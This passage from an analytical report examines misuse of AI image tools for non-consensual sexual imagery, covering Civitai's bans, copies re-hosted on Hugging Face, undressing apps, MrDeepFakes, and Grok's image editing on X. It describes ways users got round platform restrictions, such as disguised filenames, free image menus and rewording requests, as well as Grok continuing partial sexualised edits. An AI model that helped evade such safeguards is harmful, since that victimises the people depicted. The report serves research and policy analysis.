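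Civitai seems to have enforced its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors much better. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for that purpose. The site had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing roughly 5 to 10 models a month. According to Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, Civitai also kept a database of digital fingerprints to stop people from re-uploading removed models. This suggests that the site could police models as well as pictures when it treated the problem as urgent. The comparison isn't exact, since people who make illegal material have more reason to avoid a public site.

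### Paid requests for a likeness

Civitai also let users commission models and images by posting a "bounty" that described what they wanted and offered a reward in Buzz, a site currency that cost a dollar per thousand. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one request for a private person with no significant public presence online.

In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) analysed 4,847 bounties posted on Civitai between October 2023 and January 2025. They used the site's own ratings to identify explicit requests. To find requests to depict real people, they used a language model, and a human then checked the requests it found. They confirmed 323 such requests, or 6.7% of the total, and 289 of these were for depictions of women.

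Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, about 0.5% of all bounties. This figure probably understates sexual demand, because most bounties asked for a LoRA, and a requester could ask for a non-sexual likeness and then use the file to make sexual images. In one case, other users questioned the ethics of a request, and the requester replied that the photographs showed his wife. Nobody on the site could check that, and the woman had no way to confirm or deny it.

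Civitai displayed a notice on some requests, or "bounties", for real people. It told users that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed, and explained how the person depicted could have the bounty removed. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 85.6% of the 299 non-explicit requests but on only 58.3% of the 24 explicit ones. With so few explicit requests, the second percentage is imprecise, but ten of the requests that most clearly broke the rule carried no notice. The study did not test whether the notice changed anyone's behaviour.

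In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people altogether. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests continued and some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. Their data covered ten months before the ban and five months after it, but they did not publish a before-and-after comparison.

### The 2025 ban and the payment companies

Payment companies largely determined when Civitai extended the ban to models. Under pressure from them, the site prohibited several kinds of extreme sexual content in April 2025. It also stopped creators earning money from real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai's card processor still stopped handling its payments on 23 May. LA Weekly attributes that decision to the processor's discomfort with AI-generated explicit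 content in general.

The day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) said that the removal was required to continue talks with specialist payment partners, and that the company had to finish it that week. The update also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, a new US law against non-consensual intimate images.

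The ban covered celebrities and private individuals in any context, including fan art of film characters with an actor's face. This gave Civitai's moderators a much easier rule to apply, because they only had to decide whether a model depicted a real person instead of guessing whether someone would use it for sexual images.

Civitai removed the models of real people only when it risked losing card payments. 404 Media had been reporting on non-consensual images linked to the site since 2023, and Civitai had responded with narrower measures. A card processor could threaten the whole site's income, which gave Civitai a reason to act against every uploader at once, whereas payment at ElevenLabs was a small barrier for each user.

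The arrangement also worked for Civitai. In its post *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), the company reported that it had regained standard card payments through Stripe in October 2025, and credited its improved moderation. It now scans uploads for celebrities and other real people. The post contains no figures for models removed or uploads blocked.

### Copies on Hugging Face

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers had counted about 34,000 a few months earlier. Growth could explain most of the difference, since another five months at December's rate would have added about 12,000.

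Users began organising an archiving effort on the chat service Discord before the ban, and Civitai's announcement gave uploaders a short period to access their files. Volunteers then re-uploaded models to Hugging Face, some using software that copied files in batches. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so that a search for an actor's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website matched the original names to the new addresses.

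404 Media's reporter found the copies using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. The list included each file's fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the file's contents. The reporter entered details from the list into the volunteers' website and traced more than 5,000 deleted models to Hugging Face.

These 5,000 copies are about a tenth of what Civitai removed. The rest may not all be gone, since Wagner and Cetinic note that people may still have copies on their own computers or share them privately. If volunteers saved the most popular models first, the 5,000 copies could also satisfy much of the original demand, because that demand was concentrated. In Hawkins and colleagues' study, the top 100 models were 0.3% of the total but accounted for almost 10% of downloads.

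#### What Hugging Face's rules covered

It is unclear whether the copies broke Hugging Face's rules. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover nearly all of the copies. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly banned models of real people, and quoted a clause about sexual content only. The company may have changed its policy between the two accounts, or the researchers and 404 Media may have read it differently. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions.

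Enforcement appears to have depended on outsiders. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that some or all of the content posted by users named in its earlier investigation had disappeared, but most of their accounts seemed to remain. User reports are unlikely to uncover a model with a name as vague as "Test model". Matching file fingerprints would work better for finding exact copies, as it did for 404 Media, but changing even a tiny part of a file changes its fingerprint.

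Hugging Face also hosts free demonstrations that run models in a web browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) had a language model review the code of popular demonstrations. Only 3% of those that produced images or video showed signs of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

The same researchers then set up their own image-editing demonstrations, which recorded requests but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. About 61% of all requests (83% of the sexual ones) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in an uploaded picture. Other requests were for ordinary image editing, such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph.

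This is one of the few published figures that resemble a misuse rate, because Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded ordinary requests along with harmful ones. They could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. They call their result a lower bound because they did not advertise the demonstrations for sexual use. But the figure may also be inflated, because people whom other services had refused may have been especially likely to try a free demonstration, and those who got an error message may have reworded their request and tried again.

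### Evidence from before and after

Nobody has published a count of non-consensual images made with Civitai's models before and after the May 2025 ban. The closest measurement concerns the stricter content rules of April 2025. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one of the sites prohibited or restricted. They found 23,947, mostly for sexual content or copyrighted characters.

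Civitai introduced its stricter rules on 23 April. Creators added 451 of these models to the site in April and 446 in May, a fall of about 1%. On 24 April, a large batch of Civitai models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy.

Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, but the archive copies or links to models from other sites, so many of the originals may have stayed on Civitai. The monthly counts may also understate the effect. The researchers' data ran to May 2026, and models that Civitai had deleted before they searched would probably be missing from both months.

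Only 935 of the 23,947 models were of real people. Wang and colleagues searched for keywords in public descriptions and did not try to find every model, so they would have missed most of the disguised copies on Hugging Face. Their count therefore does not show that 97% of the 34,000 models of real people on Civitai before the ban had gone.

The count on Hugging Face rose from 197 models in December 2024 to more than 5,000 after the ban, but the two figures came from different methods. Hawkins and colleagues looked only for fairly popular models with recognisable names, whereas 404 Media traced hidden files. Models were certainly re-uploaded, but the difference between the figures doesn't measure how much the total grew.

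A broader search does not help much either. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched terms associated with abusive images, but those terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many harmless models.

The people who make the images provide better evidence about what remained available. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where users request and share sexual images of real people. The posts date from early 2026, more than eight months after the ban. Links in them led to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, including 864 LoRAs of specific people. Almost all of the 1,451 were available through a single archive, which the researchers decline to name. Of the models shared there, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least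 once.

Deletion had clearly not put these models out of reach of the board's users. But Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, so their data omits any model that had vanished completely, and the 63% is not a survival rate.

### Whether removal still raises the cost

Removing models can reduce misuse even if copies survive. Before the ban, anyone could type an actor's name into Civitai, look at sample pictures and download a model. Afterwards, they had to know that an archive existed and how to use it. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the change would make non-consensual images significantly harder to create, "at least temporarily". As with VibeVoice, the change probably affected casual users most.

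The ban also removed some of the rewards for making new models. The money was trivial, since tips for all celebrity models totaled about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model. Attention may have mattered more. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, and a disguised file on Hugging Face brings its maker no such recognition. Supply also depended on a small number of enthusiasts. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 uploaders, one of whom had made 975 models. If even a few of the most active stopped, the number of new models would fall noticeably.

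The archives, too, are vulnerable because they are concentrated in relatively few accounts. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files for harmful models of all kinds to 424 Hugging Face accounts. Hugging Face could quickly remove a large share of the copies by acting against those accounts, though the volunteers could open new accounts or move to another host.

The main objection is that the most committed abusers are affected least. On the 4chan board, people who know how to generate images fulfil requests from people who don't. Only the first group has to find the models, so one person who knows of an archive can make images for many others. The number of images could therefore fall much less than the number of people who download models, though neither effect has been measured.

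Any protection from the ban went mainly to famous people, who have enough public photographs to train a LoRA and enough admirers to make one popular. Newer tools can undress or animate a person from a single photograph, without a model of that person. Of the 24,105 sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified on the board, 55.8% depicted people whom their software did not classify as celebrities. The software was right about 88% of the time in a test on 100 images, so the exact share is uncertain. In Bouchaud and Semenzin's experiment on Hugging Face, only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable individuals.

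## Undressing apps and deepfake forums

Operators of undressing services advertise the misuse itself, whereas people who misused voice cloners and image models usually departed from the advertised purpose. A customer uploads a photo of a clothed person, and the software replaces the clothing with a generated image of a nude body. After AI-generated nude images of schoolgirls upset a community in southern Spain, a juvenile court sentenced 15 of their classmates to a year's probation. Fortune (2024) reports that the tool used to make the images was still online, advertised with the slogan "undress any photo". The advertised use therefore passes both the task test and the purpose test.

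### What the services promise and forbid

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) give the most systematic account of these services in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. In July 2024 they went through 20 undressing websites as a customer would, from the landing page to account deletion, and recorded what each one offered. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their results describe what the operators advertised, not how well the software worked.

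| What the researchers looked for | Websites (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Specialises in undressing women | 19 |
| Offers to place the person in a sexual scene | 9 |
| Asks users to confirm that they are adults | 14 |
| Requires the consent of the person in the photograph | 10 |
| Mentions that consent outside the terms of service | 7 |
| Requires the person in the photograph to be an adult | 7, all in the terms of service only |
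| Verifies consent | 0 |

The services were cheap, charging an average of 31 cents per image on the lowest paid tier, with prices from 6 cents to $1. Eight sites produced a free image but blurred or watermarked it to encourage payment. Seven included watermark removal in their most expensive subscription, so customers could pay more to remove a mark that might have warned viewers the image was fake.

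Customers could also earn money by recruiting others. Eight sites ran affiliate programmes, and the six that disclosed their rates paid between 25% and 50% of the revenue from new customers. Five sites sold access to their software so that others could open their own undressing services.

Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia, studied 29 undressing apps in *There Are No Limits!* (2025). According to Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, all 29 could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. Given a man's photograph, the other 17 gave him a female body. One operator boasted that its product "effectively subjects female bodies to the male gaze". Twenty-six of the apps had a free trial or free tier.

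Williams chose apps that appeared to exist mainly for making non-consensual images and that required users and subjects to be adults. The sample therefore cannot show what share of all image editors have this purpose, and it leaves out some of the least restrictive services.

Almost half of the 29 operators offered some way to have the images they sold taken down, in some cases specifically for images made without the subject's consent. This was of limited use, because operators typically promised in their privacy policies to delete images after a short time or once the customer had downloaded them, and a takedown request would not remove the customer's copy.

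### The rules of MrDeepFakes

The contradiction between advertising and rules is easiest to see at MrDeepFakes, a website that closed in 2025. It had videos and a forum where people discussed techniques and commissioned work. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected the site's public records in late 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. By then it hosted about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The researchers identified 3,803 people in the videos. Of the 1,942 most often depicted, 95.3% were women.

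The operators advertised a "celebrity deepfake porn tube site" and said its purpose was to provide a "safe-haven without censorship". Yet their rules prohibited showing celebrities "in a negative manner", and gave humiliation as an example. Almost any woman would find it humiliating to appear in one of these videos. The operators seem to have enforced even their narrower reading of the rule poorly, since searches for terms related to violence, abuse and humiliation found 1,017 videos.

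Another rule allowed deepfakes only of celebrities, defined partly by follower count (at least 100,000 on Instagram, for example). Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people fell far short of that definition, including 29 with no online presence. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, who had little or no following on social media.

Consent came up when customers wanted deepfakes of themselves. A moderator warned that some creators would want proof of their identity before starting, but nobody had to prove anything to request a deepfake of a celebrity.

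The forum held 830 requests for paid work, and 94.7% of them received a reply. In the 58 posts with a usable price, prices ranged from $1 to $1,500 and averaged $87.50 a video, about 280 times the average price of an undressed image. In eight requests, the buyer stated that the target was not a celebrity, although the forum's rules prohibited such targets. One buyer asked for a video of someone they described as their partner, and later thanked the seller for making it within a week from a few photographs.

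### The same function in harmless words

App stores contain many products that can do the same thing but have innocent descriptions, such as face-swapping apps, which put one person's face on another's body. A typical listing reads "Want to make your friends laugh?", according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 such apps by hand for *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*. They found that 109 could produce a sexual deepfake and another 16 refused only some attempts.

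The store's rules may encourage this wording. Google prohibits apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing, even as a prank, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. A developer can comply with a rule about claims by rewording the app's description, so stricter policing of descriptions makes them less informative to customers, parents and regulators.

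Some of these developers probably never intended sexual use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people in the fashion industry use clothes-changing tools. It also notes that online guides recommend general image editors for undressing people, although this was not the software's main purpose. Daffalla and colleagues' results, like Consumer Reports' test of voice cloners, show what a product can do but don't measure how often people use it that way.

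Download totals have the same weakness. The apps found in the searches for the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, and 31 were rated suitable for minors, but many of the downloads may have been for ordinary photo editing. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a much larger figure from the same organisation, $3.9 billion, but it includes general products such as the chatbot Grok.

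### Stated uses as evidence of intent

An offer to undress the person in any photo is strong evidence of what an operator expects customers to do, but it isn't quite proof, because adults could upload pictures of themselves. Gibson and colleagues looked for services that supported only such uses. They point out that pornography sites already have ways to check consent, such as requiring two identity documents for each performer, reviewing uploads manually, and comparing faces with verified identities. None of the 20 undressing sites used any of these checks.

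Design choices like this are better evidence of what an operator wants than a slogan alone. An operator who wanted only consenting adults as customers would have little reason to use the phrase "your girlfriend" when addressing them, as some of the sites did.

Half of the sites Gibson and colleagues studied explicitly prohibited non-consensual use, so they pass the rule test. Their operators evidently foresaw the abuse. But these clauses, like the boxes customers tick at voice-cloning services, mainly shift blame to the customer.

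An innocent description is weak evidence that an app is harmless. A developer who advertises an app for making friends laugh may be careless, may be deceptive, or may have built an app that does refuse sexual requests. Testing the app can at least show whether it refuses them.

The public loses very little when a service is shut down if its advertised use is the abuse. In February 2026, a group of internet safety organisations signed a letter calling for a complete ban on undressing tools. Thorn, the child-protection nonprofit, signed it even though it seldom supports banning a technology outright, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

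Such a ban is hard to draft. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block it as unconstitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) calls the technology terrible but the law very badly drafted. A law limited to services that advertise undressing would be easier to define, but it would miss general tools such as Grok. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok made millions of sexualised images of real people within weeks.

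### Where the users of MrDeepFakes went

MrDeepFakes closed in early May 2025. According to a notice on its homepage, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and data loss made it impossible to continue (WUSF, 2025). On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the provider to withdraw.

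No study has followed individual users from MrDeepFakes to other sites, but there are some indirect signs of where demand could go. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for sexual AI services on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers, and 74.9% of the sellers had joined in 2025. But those sellers may not have come from MrDeepFakes, and many of them marketed to people who sell content on subscription sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* describes advertisements that use the names of defunct tools to attract people searching for those tools.

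#### A test on three forums

The best evidence comes from *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They measured weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two sexual-content sites, which they call Website A and Website B. They treated the House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes as one event.

To allow for unrelated growth or decline, the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section from other pornographic sections of the same site. The method finds weights *w*, none negative and adding up to 1, so that a weighted mix of the other sections closely follows the deepfake section before the event:

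expected activity in week *t* = *w*₁*Y*₁ₜ + *w*₂*Y*₂ₜ + …

Here *Y*₁ₜ is the activity in the first comparison section that week. If a mix of 60% of one section and 40% of another matched the deepfake section's activity until April, the same mix afterwards estimates what that activity would have been without the event. The effect is the actual activity minus that estimate.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had targeted it. They ranked all the sections by how much worse the fit became after the event. If the deepfake section ranks first of 27, the *p*-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

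| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI and fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, AI and fakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
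| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

Some of these increases are large. Website A's section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the study, so a gap of 737 is about half a typical week's posts. On Website B, the gap in AI-generated posts is closer to an eighth. The researchers also read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for AI-made sexual images of real people, mostly private individuals such as girlfriends, co-workers and classmates.

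Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event moved activity between sites instead of suppressing it. Their data support the finding that activity on these forums had no sustained fall well, but it is less certain that activity moved, because they did not track individual users. They also did not compare the gains with the activity lost with MrDeepFakes, so the net change is unknown. Better image generators could also have raised activity in AI sections without affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison group.

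The study provides even less evidence about the law alone, because its design cannot separate the vote's effect from the closure's. The law may have deterred some people while the closure sent a larger number to the forums, which would still produce a rise. The law's requirement that platforms remove images after a complaint also began only in May 2026, eight months after the data end. The researchers saw no evidence that removals were taking place.

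Each site has its own complications:

- On Website A, activity began to exceed the expected level in mid-March, before the vote. That was also when a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act fell. Moving the start of the analysis to 16 March left the gap in posts much the same, at 762.7, but it could not identify the cause.
- Website B's "AI-generated" tag can include images of people who do not exist. Its "fakes" tag, for pictures altered to look like someone else, showed no significant change.
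- 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April. With only ten sections in the ranking, its *p*-value could not have been lower than 0.10, so the result could never reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Pressure on the companies behind the services

MrDeepFakes closed because a supplier left, which suggests that other services might be vulnerable in the same way. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the businesses these services rely on, including search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, developer platforms and payment processors.

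#### Advertising and referrals

In June 2025, Meta announced a commitment to stop the promotion of undressing apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools aimed at British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July that year, though some may have run before Meta's announcement.

Removing every advertisement would probably have a modest direct effect on traffic. Display advertising brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten most popular undressing sites, while 52.4% came from people who went straight to the site and 25% from search engines. But some direct visitors may have first heard of a site through an advertisement.

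Rewards for customers who recruit others may matter more. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined 3,683 Reddit posts that mentioned undressing apps. In October 2025, one operator changed its terms so that it could cancel customers' reward credits. Mentions of the app then dwindled, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. This evidence covers only one app and measures promotion rather than use, but it suggests that much of the enthusiasm was for the credits.

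#### Payments

Payment companies pressured Civitai into banning models of real people. Undressing sites are less vulnerable to such pressure. Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, five accepted nothing else, and four offered discounts of 10% to 20% for using it. Still, eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards, so pressure on ordinary payment firms would have inconvenienced many customers.

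The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported that by 2026 many sites displayed familiar payment brands to reassure customers but routed the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some sites and most undressing bots on the messaging app Telegram accepted Telegram's own currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

#### App stores

Apple and Google have repeatedly removed undressing apps, mostly after outsiders found them. The Tech Transparency Project first counted 55 on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*. AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store* reports that Apple removed at least 28 in January 2026, but that such apps later appeared in its search advertisements. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found such apps easily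 in March, but by June the same searches no longer returned them.

Despite that improvement, San Francisco's City Attorney demanded in July that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). In December, Sherman, who campaigns against these apps, cited a Wired investigation that found a network of more than 400 apps capable of making deepfakes. If a search for "undress" returns no apps, they may be gone, or their developers may now describe them differently.

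#### The San Francisco lawsuit

San Francisco sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in August 2024 and later added others. By February 2026 two defendants had settled, the city expected default judgments against at least three more, and it was still trying to serve papers on another. City Attorney David Chiu told Mantzarlis that 11 of the sites had shut down, "at least in California". Some may still operate elsewhere, because an operator can block Californian visitors and stay open to everyone else. The count in an earlier statement from his office, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, also includes both sites that are offline and sites that Californians cannot reach.

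Published traffic figures do not reveal how much use fell:

| Period | Sites counted | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | The 16 sites in the original lawsuit | 200 million visits in six months |
| October 2025 | The main address of one widely reported service | 1.98 million visits in the month |
| Early 2026 | 181 undressing sites | More than 40 million unique visitors a month |

The first figure comes from The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*, the second from Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, and the third from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The 2024 total averages about 33 million visits a month, but one person can make many visits, and the 2026 count covers far more sites. The lawsuit could have greatly reduced traffic to the original 16 sites while customers moved to the others.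 Nobody has published monthly figures for both sued and unsued sites, which would help show whether that happened.

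## Grok on X: image editing before and after restrictions

In late December 2025, users of the social network X could alter a photograph in another person's post and publish the result by tagging Grok in a single reply. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Its public account on X answers users who tag it, and xAI had just improved the chatbot's image editing. If someone tagged Grok under a woman's photograph and asked it to put her in a bikini, the altered picture appeared in the same thread, where she and everyone else could see it. Undressing sites require more steps, because users have to find the site, upload a photograph and then share the result somewhere else.

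Grok posted these pictures publicly, so outsiders could sample them, which they can't do with pictures from private chatbots or undressing sites. Several groups took samples at the height of the abuse, and X then introduced two restrictions less than a week apart. This is probably the best-measured attempt to limit misuse of an image tool, although nobody took the same measurement before and after the restrictions.

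### The written rules and Musk's bikini picture

xAI's acceptable-use policy prohibited sexualising children, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). X's own terms prohibited non-consensual sexualised content, as CIR's *Grok’d*, a research group's analysis of the abuse, points out. Between them, the two sets of rules pass the rule test.

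They were less clear about the most typical request, which was to show an adult in a bikini. Such a picture isn't nudity, and many people post similar pictures of themselves. The edits were abusive because the people in the photographs had not agreed to them, and Grok had no way to check whether they had.

Musk, by contrast, had presented Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with stricter guidelines on explicit requests (Christopher, *Elon Musk's Grok bot restricts sexual image generation after global outcry*). In the weeks before the abuse spread, he complained at an xAI meeting about the guardrails on the company's image generator, and three key members of the safety team left, including the head of product safety (KEYT, carrying a CNN report). On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, along with a picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed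 body superimposed on it.

The promotion passes the task test unusually closely, since Musk, the company's owner, demonstrated the same edit that users then applied to strangers. It narrowly fails the purpose test, because Musk's bikini picture was of himself and he could consent to it. His posts were a much better guide to what users would do than the policies, which alone would have led a reader to expect Grok to refuse many of these requests.

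X had also published three annual risk reports under a European Union law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X mentioned Grok as a potential risk in none of them. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

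### From 311,762 images to 4.4 million

The most complete count is in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

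The timing suggests that Musk's posts helped cause the surge, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. Users had been making such requests since late December, the editing feature was new, and people could learn what to type from each altered picture. The count also covers images of every kind.

Four sources estimated how many of the images were sexualised: the New York Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse; the research group AI Forensics; and the independent researcher Genevieve Oh. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) presents AI Forensics' results, and *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) describes Oh's count.

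| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |
| Oh | One day's output in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |

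#### How the estimates reached 41% and 65%

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find the images that contained women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. Applying the resulting 41% to all 4.4 million images gives an estimate of 1.8 million sexual images of women, which the newspaper calls conservative.

The CCDH drew its 20,000 images at random and counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. A language model classified the images, and staff checked every image of a child by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber. The model classified 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualised. The CCDH applied that share to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made in those 11 days and estimated that about 3 million were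 sexualised (The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

Much of the gap between 41% and 65% exists because the CCDH also counted men and children. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If the same was true of the CCDH's sample, about 53% of its images were sexualised images of women. The remaining 12 points probably reflect the newspaper's stricter sorting and the slightly different dates. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 43% of images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41%. The teams used different software, but their estimates roughly agree when they count the same thing.

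The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes "at least" 23,000, but that number is the middle of the range rather than a minimum.

Oh's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the others. Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from Grok, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes. If those 6,700 were 85% of Grok's output, Grok was making about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour, but the newspaper's total works out at more than 20,000. Either Oh chose a quiet day or, more likely, the collection missed many images. If it missed ordinary pictures more often than sexual ones, the 85% figure is too high.

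None of these figures is strictly a misuse rate. The Journal notes that the CCDH did not say how many images people had made without the subject's consent, and an outsider could hardly have found out. Some users asked for pictures of themselves. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted their own photographs with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests. Of all replies that tagged Grok, for any purpose, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster.

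### The payment restriction of 8–9 January

On Thursday 8 January, X began limiting image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, and by Friday other users were getting replies from Grok that they needed a subscription. The feature had been free, with daily limits (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026)). A subscription cost $8 a month. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* found that subscribers could still reply to strangers' photographs with sexual requests, and that everyone on X could see the results.

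Tech Brew (2026) reports that people found simple workarounds to the restriction within hours. According to NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction*, anyone could still edit a picture on X for free by opening the image's menu or pressing on the image in the app, and then post the result. The separate Grok app and website also remained free. CIR found that the website required no login, payment card or proof of age.

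Conger and colleagues write that the payment restriction significantly reduced the number of images. Because they had daily counts, this is the best available evidence that charging worked, but their article gives no figure for the size of the drop. The drop is also in the total number of images, so it doesn't show whether the misuse rate fell.

Part of the fall might have happened without a charge, because online crazes fade. If Grok's output had returned to its level before Musk's posts, the number of images would have fallen by 93% with no restriction. To separate fading interest from the effect of the charge, researchers would need to compare subscribers, who kept the feature, with users who lost it. The fall among subscribers over the same days would show roughly how much interest had faded. X could make this comparison from its own records but has not published one.

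### The block of 14 January

Six days after the payment restriction began, X said it had introduced a technical block to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied to everyone, including subscribers (Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026)). X was more lenient with newly generated pictures, blocking revealing ones of real people only where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

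The block appears to have worked best against requests for bikinis, the specific request that had caused the scandal. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored these requests but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that by early February the public Grok account no longer produced "the same flood" of sexualised images.

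CIR had argued for blocking key phrases. More than half of the 1,625 requests it collected from one hour on 7 January used similar or repeated wording that served no purpose except to undress or degrade someone. Blocking such phrases would have been quick and cheap, and it is hard to see why X had not already done so. But CIR's figure probably overstates how many requests this would stop, because CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, and users can change their wording once a phrase stops working.

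#### Reuters' tests of the chatbot

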